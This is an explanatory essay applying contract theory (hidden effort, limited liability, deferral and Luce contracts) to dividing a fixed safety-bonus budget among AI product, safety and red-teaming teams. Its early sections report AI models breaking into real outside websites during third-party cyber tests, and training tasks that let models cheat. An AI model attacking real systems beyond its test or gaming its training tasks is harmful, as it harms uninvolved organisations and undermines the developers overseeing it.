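# Allocating Safety Bonuses Among AI Teams and Contractors Under a Fixed Budget

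## The problem: one budget, several teams, effort that cannot be seen

Contract theory studies how to pay for work when the payer cannot see how hard anyone is trying. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their work in the field. A principal gives an agent a task and promises a payment that depends on the result, and the agent then decides how much effort to put in. An AI developer faces the same problem when it sets aside a fixed sum to reward safety work. Several teams, inside and outside the company, affect how safe a model is. The developer cannot watch them closely, and it can withhold a bonus from a team that does badly but cannot fine it.

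Suppose the bonus budget is $1 million and three groups have a claim to it: a product team, an internal safety team, and an outside red-teaming firm, whose staff attack a model to find its flaws. This example is hypothetical, but in the summer of 2026 several AI companies had to explain how much of this kind of work they could see.

The product team builds what customers use, and much of its safety work is maintenance, such as cutting back access to sensitive systems or retiring old infrastructure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that year. The company set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. A developer can check whether a team has met criteria like these more easily than it can see which shortcuts the engineers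 took to meet them.

The safety team's job includes reviewing the tasks a model trains on, because a task that the model can cheat at may teach it to cheat. The developer can count the warnings that reviewers clear but cannot see how much thought they gave each one. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

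An outside firm's effort is the hardest to see. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that Irregular, one of its testing contractors, mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and that a model then broke into a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. OpenAI learned of this from Irregular. Models from Meta and Anthropic also compromised outside organisations during tests with the same firm, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic generally checked outside evaluations only by automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Rep. Casar's office, in the US House of Representatives, noted in a letter to Anthropic that by the company's own account the earliest incident dated from April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months.

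This does not mean that anyone at Irregular was careless, because a firm can check its network carefully and still miss a setting. A careless firm can also go years without an incident, so the developer has to guess how careful a firm was from whether an incident occurred.

### Hidden effort, and what a bonus does to it

Economists call effort that the payer cannot observe hidden effort. *One Action Too Many* (2025) gives the example of a start-up whose product's success may depend on whether every engineer reviews code carefully. If the founder could see that care, she could pay for it directly. Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing*, note that if effort were visible, the problem would reduce to a kind of packing problem, in which the payer chooses the most valuable set of workers whose costs fit within the budget and covers those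 costs. When effort is hidden, the payer has to base payment on results instead. In this literature, a contract is a promise, made in advance, of how much the payer will pay for each possible result.

*Luce contracts* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2024) uses a model simple enough to calculate by hand. Each team has its own task, at which it succeeds or fails. The team chooses its probability of success, p, and a higher p takes more effort. In the version with the simplest costs, that effort costs the team C·p²/2, where C measures how hard the task is for that team. Cost here means anything the team would rather avoid, from working long hours to dropping other projects.

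The higher a team's chance of success already is, the more it costs the team to raise it by a given amount. If one unit of money is $1 million and C = 2, going from no chance to 10% costs the team $10,000, while going from 40% to 50% costs it $90,000.

Now the developer promises a bonus b if the team succeeds and nothing if it fails. On average the team gains

b·p − C·p²/2.

Raising p slightly brings in extra pay at the rate b and extra cost at the rate C·p. The team does best where the two rates are equal, which gives

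p = b/C.

This is the team's best response to the contract. Take C = 2 and a bonus of $500,000, so b = 0.5. The team chooses p = 0.25. It collects $125,000 on average and puts in effort that costs it $62,500. The other $62,500 is rent, meaning what a team receives beyond the cost of its effort. If it aimed for a 20% or a 30% chance instead, it would clear $60,000 either way, so it has no reason to move. (All the worked figures are arithmetic on invented cases. They do not estimate anything about a real team.)

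Effort costs the developer more when it can't see that effort. If the developer could see what this team was doing, $1 million would cover the full cost of making success certain, since C·p²/2 equals 1 when p = 1. If it can only reward success, promising the same $1 million yields a success probability of only p = 0.5. The developer then pays $500,000 on average for effort that costs the team $250,000.

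The formula applies only up to b = C, where the team is certain to succeed and a larger bonus adds nothing. Goel and Hann-Caruthers point out that the developer has no allocation problem if it can afford to promise every team that much. For three teams with C = 2, that would take $6 million. With $1 million, the developer cannot make even one team certain to succeed, so it must choose how to divide the money.

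When there are several teams, one team's bonus may also depend on how the others do. Suppose two teams, both with C = 2, compete for $1 million. A lone winner takes all of it, and if both succeed they get half each. If the second team had no chance of succeeding, success would be worth the full $1 million to the first, which would choose p = 0.5. But if the second team also chooses 0.5, success is worth only $0.75 million to the first on average, and its best response drops to 0.375. The second team then adjusts to the first team's lower effort, and so on until both choose 0.4. At that point success is worth $0.8 million on average to each team, and the best response is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing its own effort while the others keep to theirs.

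Some contracts have more than one equilibrium, such as one in which every team works and another in which none does. Goel and Hann-Caruthers follow custom in assuming that the developer gets the equilibrium it prefers, which seems generous. They also assume that the developer knows each team's costs, that teams care only about their average gain, and that one team's success does not make another's more or less likely. These are strong assumptions for the $1 million case, since a red-teaming firm presumably knows its own costs much better than its client does. They are still a reasonable place to start, because a contract that fails under them is unlikely to do better without them.

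### What kind of money is it?

When pay depends on results, the developer does not know in advance how much it will spend. "A budget of $1 million" can then mean at least three things, and the best contract is different for each.

The bonus budget may be an exclusive-use budget with a hard cap. Goel and Hann-Caruthers define this as a sum that total payments can never exceed, and any unspent part is worth nothing to the payer. Their example is a restricted fund, but a bonus fund that lapses at the end of the year would also fit. The developer gains nothing by saving, so it wants as much success as the money will buy.

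The budget cap is most restrictive when there are several teams. If the developer promises each of our three groups a fixed bonus, the promises together cannot exceed $1 million, because all three groups might succeed. At $333,000 each, with C = 2 for every team, each team chooses p = 1/6. All three then succeed in only one round in 216 on average, and the average payout is about $167,000. Feldman and colleagues describe the same problem in crowdsourced work as "reserving budget for payments that may never be made". Luce contracts use this reserve by dividing the whole budget among the highest-priority successful teams in proportion to preset weights.

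A limit on average spending is looser. It suits a developer that runs many bonus rounds and can make up for an expensive one later. The same three teams could have bonuses of about $816,000 each. They would choose p = 0.41, well over twice their effort under the stricter limit, and the average bill would be $1 million. In about 7% of rounds, all three would succeed and the developer would owe $2.45 million, so it should promise these bonuses only if it can cover the extra $1.45 million.

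This difference affects the form of the best scheme as well as its size. *Maximal Procurement under a Budget* (2024) studies a related problem in which suppliers hide their costs and there is no hidden effort. The best scheme gives the same terms to suppliers across a range of costs when the cap holds in every outcome, but has no such range when only average payments are limited. The result does not carry over directly to bonuses, but it suggests that a scheme designed for a limit on average payments may not suit a cap that holds in every outcome.

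Finally, the budget may be ordinary money, so the developer keeps whatever it does not pay out. Contract theory usually assumes this. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) surveys models in which the payer maximizes the expected reward from the project minus the expected payments. If a success is worth v to the developer, it gains v − b each time the team succeeds. The team succeeds with probability b/C, so the developer chooses b to maximize (v − b)·b/C, which gives b = v/2. If success is worth $1 million, the developer offers $500,000, even if it has the full $1 million available.

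For a single team with C = 2 and a success worth $1 million, the three budgets compare as follows.

| Kind of budget | Bonus for success | Success probability | Average payout | Largest payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-use, hard cap of $1 million | $1 million | 0.50 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Limit of $1 million on average spending, savings worth nothing | $1.41 million | 0.71 | $1 million | $1.41 million |
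| Ordinary money, $1 million available | $500,000 | 0.25 | $125,000 | $500,000 |

So the developer has to know what it wants before it can say which contract is best. *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) separates three aims: profit, the probability of success, and welfare, which is the value of the work minus its cost to the people doing it. In one of its examples, one worker is far more useful than all the others together but will make the effort only if paid the full value of success. Hiring that worker is the best choice for a payer who wants success, but it brings the payer no profit.

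The same paper shows that cutting the budget to a half or a third reduces whatever the payer was aiming for by roughly the same proportion at worst, which is some comfort for developers with little to spend. This holds when the workers can be useful without one another's help and the smaller budget is still enough to motivate any one of them alone. A single team in the model above behaves this way, since halving b halves p.

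### Efficient effort, and four ways to fall short of it

Effort is efficient when its marginal cost to the team equals its marginal value to the developer. At success probability p, the marginal cost is C·p and the marginal value is v, so the efficient success probability is v/C. With v = 1 and C = 2, this is 0.5.

A team chooses the efficient effort, v/C, only if its bonus is the full v. A developer spending ordinary money will not offer that much, because it would keep none of the gain from a success. By offering half, it keeps $125,000 on average and gets half the efficient effort. Effort can also be too high, as with the 0.71 in the table, where the last part of the effort costs the team more than it is worth to the developer. A developer that gets no value from unspent money has no reason to avoid this.

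When people call a bonus scheme inefficient, they may mean one of four things, often that teams put in too little effort. For example, in the three-team case with fixed bonuses under a hard cap, each team chooses an effort of 1/6, when the efficient level is 1/2.

A bigger bonus can also lead a team to put more effort into the wrong task. If the safety team's bonus depended on how many warnings it cleared, the easiest way to earn it would be to dismiss them. Such a bonus would reward the same mistake Anthropic's reviewers made, although Anthropic's account does not mention pay, so this does not explain what happened there.

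The developer may also get its effort from the wrong team. Suppose two teams' successes are equally valuable, but one team has C = 2 and the other has C = 4. If each is offered a bonus of $400,000, they choose p = 0.2 and p = 0.1. Together they average 0.3 successes, and their effort costs them $60,000 in total. If the developer instead offers the first team $200,000 and the second $800,000, perhaps because the second has the harder job and seems to need more encouragement, the probabilities swap. The average is still 0.3 successes, but the effort now costs $90,000.

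Some of the money may also reward luck. The basic model excludes this by assuming that a team that makes no effort never succeeds. Real safety results often depend partly on luck, since a year without an incident may be due both to the safety team's work and to nobody having attacked. Suppose the team with C = 2 and a bonus of $500,000 has a 50% chance of a good result before it does anything. Its effort still adds 0.25 to that probability, because luck does not change what extra effort earns. But the average payout rises from $125,000 to $375,000, and the additional $250,000 produces no extra effort. The extra money goes to the team, but under a hard cap it cannot then be used to motivate anyone else.

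The standard remedy is to reward results that provide evidence of effort. Goel and Hann-Caruthers count this rule, the informativeness principle, among the key findings on contracts with a single agent. Payment schemes can also be simpler when workers cannot succeed by luck. In the crowdsourcing model of Feldman and colleagues, if workers either make the effort or don't, and those who don't can never produce anything of value, the payer can base each worker's contract on that worker's characteristics alone and still get at least a sixth of what the best possible plan would achieve. If workers who make no effort can sometimes produce something of value, contracts this simple can do arbitrarily badly.

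Raising the bonus also raises the amount paid for luck. If the developer in the last example doubles the bonus to $1 million, the team's effort doubles, but so does the amount paid for luck, to $500,000.

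## What changes when a bonus cannot fall below zero

Every payment in the examples so far has been zero or more. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) credits Sappington (1983) with the standard model of this restriction, called limited liability. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give two reasons for assuming limited liability. It reflects the unequal positions of payer and agent, and it rules out trivial but unrealistic solutions, the best known of which is to have the team buy its own project.

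### A fee the team cannot pay

If a success by the team with C = 2 is worth $1 million, a developer that keeps whatever it does not spend offers a $500,000 bonus. The team's success probability is then 0.25, half the efficient level.

The developer stops there because a larger bonus would also increase the team's rent. Offering $510,000 would raise the success probability by half a percentage point, which is worth $5,000 to the developer, but it would raise the average payout by $5,050, because the team would also collect the larger bonus for successes it would have had anyway. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, count this trade-off between incentives and rents among the main ones in the theory. Here the team keeps a rent of $62,500. After the cost of effort, the project is worth $187,500 on average, compared with a possible $250,000.

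Now suppose the team could pay $250,000 up front for the right to a $1 million bonus. It would choose the efficient level of effort, which gives a 0.5 probability of success. It would collect $500,000 on average, and its effort would cost it $250,000. The remaining $250,000 would just cover the fee, leaving the team no rent. The developer would pay out the full value of each success but keep the fee, so it would end up with $250,000 instead of $125,000.

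Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, describe the same deal for a fund manager, who would buy a portfolio's return for its expected value. *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, an online textbook chapter, notes that, in general, hidden effort alone does not make a contract inefficient if the agent does not mind risk. *Providing Certainty* (2026) explains that in the standard model, if pay has no lower limit, the payer can cut it by the same amount after every result, which removes the agent's rent without changing the incentive.

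Half the time, a team pays the fee, fails, and loses $250,000. If the developer cannot collect that money, it has to go back to the smaller bonus.

A contractor with good outside offers will get a better deal and work harder. Suppose it could clear $100,000 elsewhere, more than its rent of $62,500. The developer could make up the difference with a flat payment, but it does better to raise the bonus to about $632,000, because a larger bonus also increases effort. The success probability then rises to 0.32.

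In this model, then, the ban on negative bonuses leads to too little effort but does not misdirect it. The team has one task and one way of doing it, so its effort has nowhere else to go, as it might if the team had several tasks. (The ban also matters for teams so keen on safety that the developer would charge them for the work if it could.)

With an exclusive-use budget, the developer has no reason to hold back bonus money, because it couldn't have spent the rent on anything else. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that with a single team, the developer should promise the whole budget for success. A budget of $1 million then leads the team to choose the efficient level of effort.

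The ban on negative bonuses still has some effect. A team is motivated by the gap between its pay after success and its pay after failure, and when pay can't go below zero, that gap can't exceed the budget. With a budget of $400,000, the team chooses p = 0.2. If it could add its own money to the bonus, it would contribute at most about $51,000, which would raise p to about 0.225. So when the budget is small, the team's inability to pay makes little difference compared with the shortage of money.

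### Rewarding less harm

Safety work often aims to reduce something, such as flaws or incidents. A developer might charge its teams t for each unit of harm if it could. If it can't, it may instead pay them t for each unit by which they reduce harm below a baseline.

Suppose each serious flaw that customers find after release counts as one unit of harm, t is $50,000 per flaw, and the baseline is 12 flaws a year. A team that lets four flaws through would owe $200,000 under the charge and receive $400,000 under the reward. Either way, catching one more flaw is worth $50,000 to the team. If h is the harm and H is the baseline, the team gets −t·h under the charge and t·(H − h) under the reward. The two payments differ by t·H, which does not depend on this year's effort.

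The bonus rewards a team for preventing flaws only while its flaw count is below the baseline. A team that has already let 12 flaws through by June will get no bonus, whatever it does for the rest of the year, while a charge would keep rising with every flaw.

The charge also brings in $200,000, while the reward uses $400,000 of the budget. But under a hard cap, the developer must set aside $600,000 for the reward in case customers find no flaws.

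That gives the team a reason to argue for a high baseline, and it probably knows its record better than anyone. Suppose it persuades the developer that 20 flaws a year would be normal. If the developer can add money, it pays $400,000 more for the same work. If it has only the $600,000, it must cut the reward to $30,000 per flaw, which reduces the incentive by 40%.

A team's own record from last year can be a worse baseline, even though it may look more objective. Each extra flaw would cost the team $50,000 this year and earn it $50,000 next year, so the bonus gives a team that expects to be around next year almost no reason to prevent flaws. A baseline based on other teams' records avoids this problem if their work is similar enough.

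A regulator can charge companies as well as reward them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares the two approaches in a model where one company provides a language model to several competing firms. Accidents with the language model cost those firms money, and both the provider and the firms can make accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training.

In this model, a fine raises the accident penalty and a subsidy lowers the cost of data. The firms' investment depends on the ratio of the two, so doubling the penalty has the same effect as halving the cost. An audit works more directly, by requiring a minimum level of safety investment.

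Tsoy finds that fines and audits can raise safety investment without extra funds from the regulator, but they reduce profits. If the rules are too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but the regulator must pay for them. A developer with only a bonus budget can only use subsidies.

Who receives the subsidy also matters. While the firms are paying for some safety training, a modest subsidy to the provider leads it to do more and the firms to cut back by the same amount, so total investment stays the same. The money has to go to the firms to have any effect. Once the firms have stopped investing, only a subsidy to the provider helps. A developer could make the same mistake by paying a red-teaming firm for checks that its product team then stops doing.

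Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model is a poor guide to whether fines would prevent a rare disaster. A firm that causes a disaster may be unable to pay for the damage, and then it has limited liability too.

### Success bonuses and risky plans

So far the team has chosen only how hard to work. If it can also choose how to do the job, a bonus that never falls below zero may lead it to pick a worse plan.

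Suppose a team can prepare a model for release in two ways that take equal effort. The safe plan succeeds with probability 0.55. The risky plan skips some tests and succeeds with probability 0.6, but with probability 0.1 it succeeds and then leads to an incident that costs the developer $5 million. A success is worth $1 million, and the bonus is $500,000.

| | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
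| Chance of success | 55% | 60% |
| Chance of success followed by an incident | 0% | 10% |
| Average value to the developer, before the bonus | $550,000 | $100,000 |
| Average bonus if the developer pays at once | $275,000 | $300,000 |
| Average bonus if an incident cancels it | $275,000 | $250,000 |

If the developer pays the bonus immediately, the team gains $25,000 on average by choosing the risky plan, and the developer ends up $475,000 worse off, including the larger bonus. Doubling the bonus would double the team's incentive to take the risk.

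Palomino and Prat found that non-negative pay can make people too cautious as well as reckless. In their model, a fund manager chooses both effort and risk, and the best contract pays a fixed bonus if the return passes a threshold. A higher threshold leads the manager to take more risk.

The investor uses the threshold partly to limit the manager's rent. Raising it makes the bonus harder to earn, especially for a manager who makes no effort. Lowering it leads managers to take less risk, which makes it easier to spot one who makes no effort. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the return falls when the manager departs from the efficient level of risk. If it falls a lot, the investor sets a high threshold and the manager takes too much risk. If it falls only a little, the investor sets a low threshold and the manager takes too little. Palomino and Prat can show this exactly only for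 the limiting case in which effort makes very little difference, so their result is better evidence that both errors are possible than a basis for predicting which one a developer will face.

### Holding the bonus back

The last line of the table shows a remedy, deferral. The developer holds the bonus until an incident would have come to light, and cancels it if there was one. The safe plan then pays off in 55% of cases and the risky one in 50%. No payment is negative, but the team can now lose the bonus. A clawback, which recovers a bonus after payment, is closer to a fine, and the money may already be gone.

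Banks have used both deferral and clawback since the financial crisis of 2007–08. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, adopted principles for bankers' pay in 2009 (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*). According to their 2019 slides of the same title, European Union rules for key bank employees at the time of the slides required at least three years' deferral, with clawback possible for seven years. The rules covered 1,641 people at Barclays alone.

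The argument for delaying a bonus is that careful work often shows only later, in problems that don't occur. In Inderst, Hoffmann and Opp's *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, a bank employee can put effort into winning business and into diligence, which makes later loan defaults less likely. The best date for a long-term bonus balances the benefit of waiting against the loss in the bonus's value to the recipient. To a team that discounts the future by 10% a year, $500,000 in three years is worth about $376,000 today. That delay would lead our team with C = 2 to cut its success probability from 0.25 to 0.19.

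Staff turnover makes this harder. If people who leave lose their deferred bonus, someone with an even chance of leaving within three years values it at about half its face value. If they collect it when they leave, it no longer depends on what happens afterwards. The developer can keep the bonus at risk after they leave, but must then track former staff and dissolved teams for years.

Harm may also come to light too late to reduce the bonus. Even with deferral, the risky plan in the example is more profitable for the team unless more than half of all incidents are discovered before the developer pays. The earliest of Anthropic's 2026 testing incidents went undetected for about three months, so a quarterly bonus could have gone out before anyone knew of it.

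Teams may also hide incidents, since they lose the bonus if they report one. OpenAI learned from Irregular itself about the break-in that occurred during Irregular's test. A contract that cancelled a large payment after any incident would have discouraged that report.

The developer could let a team that reports its own incident keep part of the bonus. Suppose the developer would discover 40% of incidents without help. A team that hides an incident then keeps its bonus 60% of the time, so it will report only if it can keep at least 60% of the money. If it keeps exactly 60%, the risky plan pays the team 56% of the bonus on average, and the safe plan pays 55%. Leniency gets the developer the information, which may be worth a lot, but the developer has to get better at finding incidents to make the risky plan less attractive.

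Cancelling the bonus is also sometimes too small a penalty to deter the risky plan. If that plan succeeded 70% of the time, with the same 10% chance of an incident, the team would still receive the bonus in 60% of cases under deferral, and would choose the plan. To prevent this, the developer would have to charge the team more than $250,000 after an incident, on top of cancelling the bonus.

Non-monetary rewards may partly make up for the inability to set a bonus below zero. Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz (2025), in *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments*, study a payer that can also grant promotions, larger budgets, better projects and perks. The payer would give out some of these anyway, so withholding them works as a penalty. Small changes to who receives them only slightly reduce the payer's payoff, so in the model the payer uses these rewards as incentives before adding a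 bonus. In "guardian" roles, where the performance measure mostly reveals failures, most of the incentive comes from punishing failure.

Many safety jobs seem to fit that description. But a safety team that loses staff or computing power after missing a flaw may be more likely to miss the next one. The developer should count this added risk as part of the penalty's harm, which could easily exceed the cost of a bonus.

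### When the developer can see what teams do

Some safety work is visible, such as running a required test. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, work out what non-negative payments can achieve when the payer can observe every action. In their model, an interested party wants to influence players in a game it does not control. It can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, and the players have to believe it will pay. It cannot fine anyone or forbid anything.

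The model's only assumption about how the players think is that they avoid dominated choices. A choice is dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better.

In their first example, two users each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. The fast machine is worth 6 to a user who has it alone, and the slow one is worth 4. If both pick the same machine, each gets half its value. The interested party wants them to pick different machines, so it promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast one and promises the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user now does best with the fast machine whatever the second does, and the second does best with the slow one. They choose different machines, and the interested party pays nothing. (Promises of 1 and 4 would have been enough.)

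The general result gives the cost of getting the players to choose a particular combination of actions, z:

k(z) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff before any promises, zᵢ is the action the payer wants from that player, xᵢ is any action the player could take, and z₋ᵢ means the other players do what the payer wants. The expression in brackets is what the player would gain by deviating while the others comply. The cost is the sum of each player's largest such gain. If nobody would gain by deviating, z is already a Nash equilibrium and the cost is zero.

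For the single team with C = 2, the formula gives a price of $250,000 for p = 0.5, which is what the team would save by doing nothing. The developer pays twice that on average when it can only reward success.

The calculation is easy when the developer wants one particular combination of actions. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Haydn and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the developer would accept any of several combinations, finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard even for two players, so no known method is fast in every case as the number of options grows. The paper also reports that earlier researchers had found errors in Monderer and Tennenholtz's results on this wider problem. With two or three teams that have a few options each, a developer can probably still find good promises by trial and error.

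The formula counts only what the developer ends up paying. Under a hard budget cap, the developer must also be able to afford the bonuses it promises for outcomes that should never happen. For a related class of problems, *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021) treats the budget as a limit on what the designer can do and looks for the smallest budget that works.

Suppose two product teams, A and B, can each run all the safety tests or skip some. If the other team runs them all, A gains $30,000 by skipping some and B gains $50,000. If the other team skips some, either team gains $200,000 by skipping too, because a team that runs all its tests falls behind in the race to release. According to the formula, getting both teams to run all the tests costs $80,000. But the developer must also promise a little over $200,000 to a team that runs all the tests when the other does not.

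A developer with $150,000 can afford the $80,000 but cannot credibly make the larger promise. A team that runs the tests alone gains at most $150,000 and spends $200,000, so if each team expects the other to skip the tests, both skip. Both teams running the tests is still an equilibrium, but the developer cannot ensure that they settle on it. With $250,000, the developer can make the full promise. Each team then does best to run the tests whatever the other does, so both run them and the developer still pays out only $80,000.

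## Dividing the budget when each team has its own result

Suppose two teams work on separate safety tasks. Team 1 has C = 2, and team 2, whose task is harder, has C = 4. The developer has an exclusive-use budget of $1 million with a hard cap.

One option is a piece rate, a set payment to each team for its own success. At $500,000 each, team 1 chooses a success probability of 0.25 and team 2 chooses 0.125, so the developer can expect 0.375 successes. The developer would do better to promise team 1 the whole $1 million. Team 2 would then do nothing, but team 1 would choose 0.5, raising the expected number of successes to 0.5.

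Team 1 fails half the time, though, and then the money goes unspent. So the developer can promise team 2 the same $1 million if team 2 succeeds and team 1 fails. Team 1 works as hard as before, because it still gets the full amount if it succeeds. Team 2 now gets $500,000 on average from a success, so it chooses a success probability of 0.125. The developer can expect 0.625 successes, and it never owes more than $1 million.

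Goel and Hann-Caruthers work out how far a developer can take this idea.

### The model

Goel and Hann-Caruthers's (2024) model allows any number of teams and a wider range of cost functions than C·p²/2. Team i incurs a cost cᵢ(pᵢ) to succeed with probability pᵢ. The first bit of effort costs almost nothing, and each further bit costs more than the last. The current version of their paper, *Multi-agent contract design with a budget*, gives the example of a crowdsourcing platform with a fixed sum to reward submissions.

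A contract sets each team's share of the budget for every possible set of successful teams. Given the contract and what the others are doing, team i raises its effort until

cᵢ′(pᵢ) = rᵢ,

where cᵢ′ is the marginal cost of success and rᵢ is how much more the team gets, on average, if it succeeds than if it fails.

The developer can value the teams' successes however it likes, as long as it always prefers a higher chance of success for any team. Goel and Hann-Caruthers can therefore look for a frontier without knowing the developer's exact aims. A combination of success probabilities is on the frontier if no contract within the budget could raise one team's probability without lowering another's.

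They also assume that the budget is too small to make even one team certain to succeed. In the two-team case, that means a budget of less than $2 million.

Their assumption that the developer gets the equilibrium it prefers can matter a lot when the budget is large. Suppose the developer had $6 million and promised $2 million to team 1 and $4 million to team 2, but only if both succeeded. There would be one equilibrium in which both teams were certain to succeed and another in which neither tried. With a budget of $1 million, every contract discussed below for the two teams has only one equilibrium.

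### Nothing for failure, the whole budget for success

The first theorem is that an equilibrium is on the frontier exactly when the developer pays nothing to teams that fail and divides the whole budget among those that succeed whenever at least one does. Which of these divisions is best depends on how much the developer values each team's success.

The weakness of piece rates is that they leave part of the budget unspent whenever some teams fail. An all-or-nothing team bonus, which the developer pays only if every team succeeds, is even worse here. If each of the two teams would get $500,000 when both succeed, neither makes any effort. Team 1 would choose a success probability one quarter of team 2's, and team 2 would choose one that is one eighth of team 1's, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose zero.

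Half of the proof rests on a simple piece of accounting. Suppose the developer pays nothing for failure. (It loses nothing by this, since it can get the same effort without failure payments by reducing what it pays for success.) Team i then receives cᵢ′(pᵢ) on average when it succeeds, and it succeeds with probability pᵢ. Adding up the teams gives the average total payment. The developer can pay at most its budget, B, and only when somebody succeeds, so

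Σᵢ pᵢ·cᵢ′(pᵢ) ≤ B·[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)].

The left side is what the developer must pay on average to get these success probabilities, and the right side is the most it could pay. With piece rates of $500,000, the two sides are $187,500 and about $344,000, so there is money to spare.

If the developer always pays out the full budget after a success, the two sides are equal. Suppose a lone winner takes everything and two winners get half each. The teams then choose success probabilities of 0.452 and 0.194, and both sides come to about $558,000. Raising the probabilities to 0.46 and 0.20 would require $583,000, but the developer could pay out only $568,000.

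The same thing happens in general. If one team becomes more likely to succeed, the developer can pay out more only when all the others fail. But a lone winner already gets the whole budget, so the team's average pay for success is at least the budget times the chance that all the others fail. Paying for the extra successes at the current rate therefore uses up all the extra money, and the developer has none left to raise the pay for each success, which it would have to do to get the extra effort.

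The other half of the proof has to show that a developer with money left over can always improve its contract. With one team, the developer can just raise the bonus. With several teams, a larger reward for one can reduce another's effort. Suppose the developer pays either team $500,000 if it is the only one to succeed, and pays nothing if both succeed. Team 1 chooses a success probability of 0.226 and team 2 chooses 0.097. If the developer doubles team 1's reward to $1 million, team 1 raises its probability to 0.467. Team 2 lowers its own to 0.067 because it is now less likely to be the only one to succeed.

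The developer can prevent this by also paying $250,000 to team 2 when both teams succeed. Team 2 then stays at 0.097, and team 1 still rises to 0.452. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that such an adjustment always exists, though it may require changing several payments at once.

In this model the teams compete only because the budget is limited. Economists often recommend comparing workers when the same luck affects them all, because this helps separate effort from luck. Here the tasks are independent, so a developer with enough money would pay piece rates. Feldman and colleagues note that most earlier work on how to compute contracts for many workers assumed an unlimited budget.

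In the earlier example of three groups with fixed bonuses, splitting the $1 million equally among the groups that succeed would more than double each group's probability of success, from 1/6 to about 0.35. Average spending would rise from $167,000 to $721,000.

### Weights and priorities

The theorem still leaves many contracts to choose from. The developer must decide how to divide the budget for every set of two or more winners, and the number of these sets roughly doubles with each extra team.

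Luce contracts reduce this to a short list of numbers. The developer gives each team a weight and a priority level, and several teams can have the same level. If team i is one of the successful teams at the highest level, its share of the budget is

λᵢ / (sum of λⱼ over the successful teams at the highest level),

where λ is a team's weight.

Suppose the developer puts its safety team and product team at the first level, with weights 3 and 1, and the outside red-teaming firm at the second. If the safety and product teams both succeed, the safety team gets $750,000 and the product team gets $250,000. If only one of them succeeds, it gets $1 million. The red-teaming firm gets $1 million if it succeeds and both of the others fail, and nothing otherwise.

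Luce contracts are named after R. Duncan Luce, who worked on choice. In his choice rule, the relative odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. Similarly, the ratio between two winners' rewards in a Luce contract does not depend on who else has won, as long as no winner ranks above them.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers's second main theorem is that exactly one Luce contract produces each combination of success probabilities on the frontier. The developer therefore only needs to consider Luce contracts, whatever it values. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the developer chooses n − 1 numbers for n teams. Priority levels don't add to this count, because a team with priority is like a team whose weight is infinitely larger than the others'.

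| Number of teams | Payments to set in an unrestricted contract | Free choices if winners share the whole budget | Free choices in a Luce contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 24 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 4,097 | 9 |

No two Luce contracts produce the same equilibrium. Suppose two contracts have the same priority levels but different weights. The team whose weight falls by the largest factor from the first contract to the second never gets a larger share under the second, and sometimes gets a smaller one. It would therefore make less effort if the other teams kept theirs the same, so the two contracts can't have the same equilibrium.

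The existence proof relies on the fact that any group of teams can receive at most the full budget, and only when at least one of its members succeeds. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that if a combination of probabilities respects this limit for every group, some choice of weights and priorities will produce that combination.

The theorem does not provide a quick way to find the weights. Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues (2026) say in *Anonymous Contracts* that it is unclear whether anyone can compute them efficiently when there are many teams. With two or three teams, a developer could try a range of weights in a spreadsheet if it had some idea of the teams' costs.

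### Equal shares for teams with unequal costs

With two teams, the only thing to choose is λ, team 1's share when both succeed. For costs of the form C·p²/2 and a budget of 1, the equilibrium is

p₁ = (C₂ − 1 + λ) / (C₁C₂ − λ(1 − λ)),

p₂ = (C₁ − λ) / (C₁C₂ − λ(1 − λ)).

For C₁ = 2 and C₂ = 4, the main options compare as follows.

| Contract | Team 1's success probability | Team 2's success probability | Expected successes | Average payout |
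|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing team bonus, $500,000 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Piece rates of $500,000 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | $187,500 |
| $1 million to a lone winner, nothing if both succeed | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.571 | $449,000 |
| Priority to team 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | $562,500 |
| Priority to team 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | $531,250 |
| Equal split if both succeed | 0.452 | 0.194 | 0.645 | $558,000 |

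The equal split gives the most successes, even though one team's task is twice as hard. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that this holds for any two costs of this form if the developer values the two successes equally. The formulas show why. When we add p₁ and p₂, the λs in the numerators cancel, which leaves

(C₁ + C₂ − 1) / (C₁C₂ − λ(1 − λ)).

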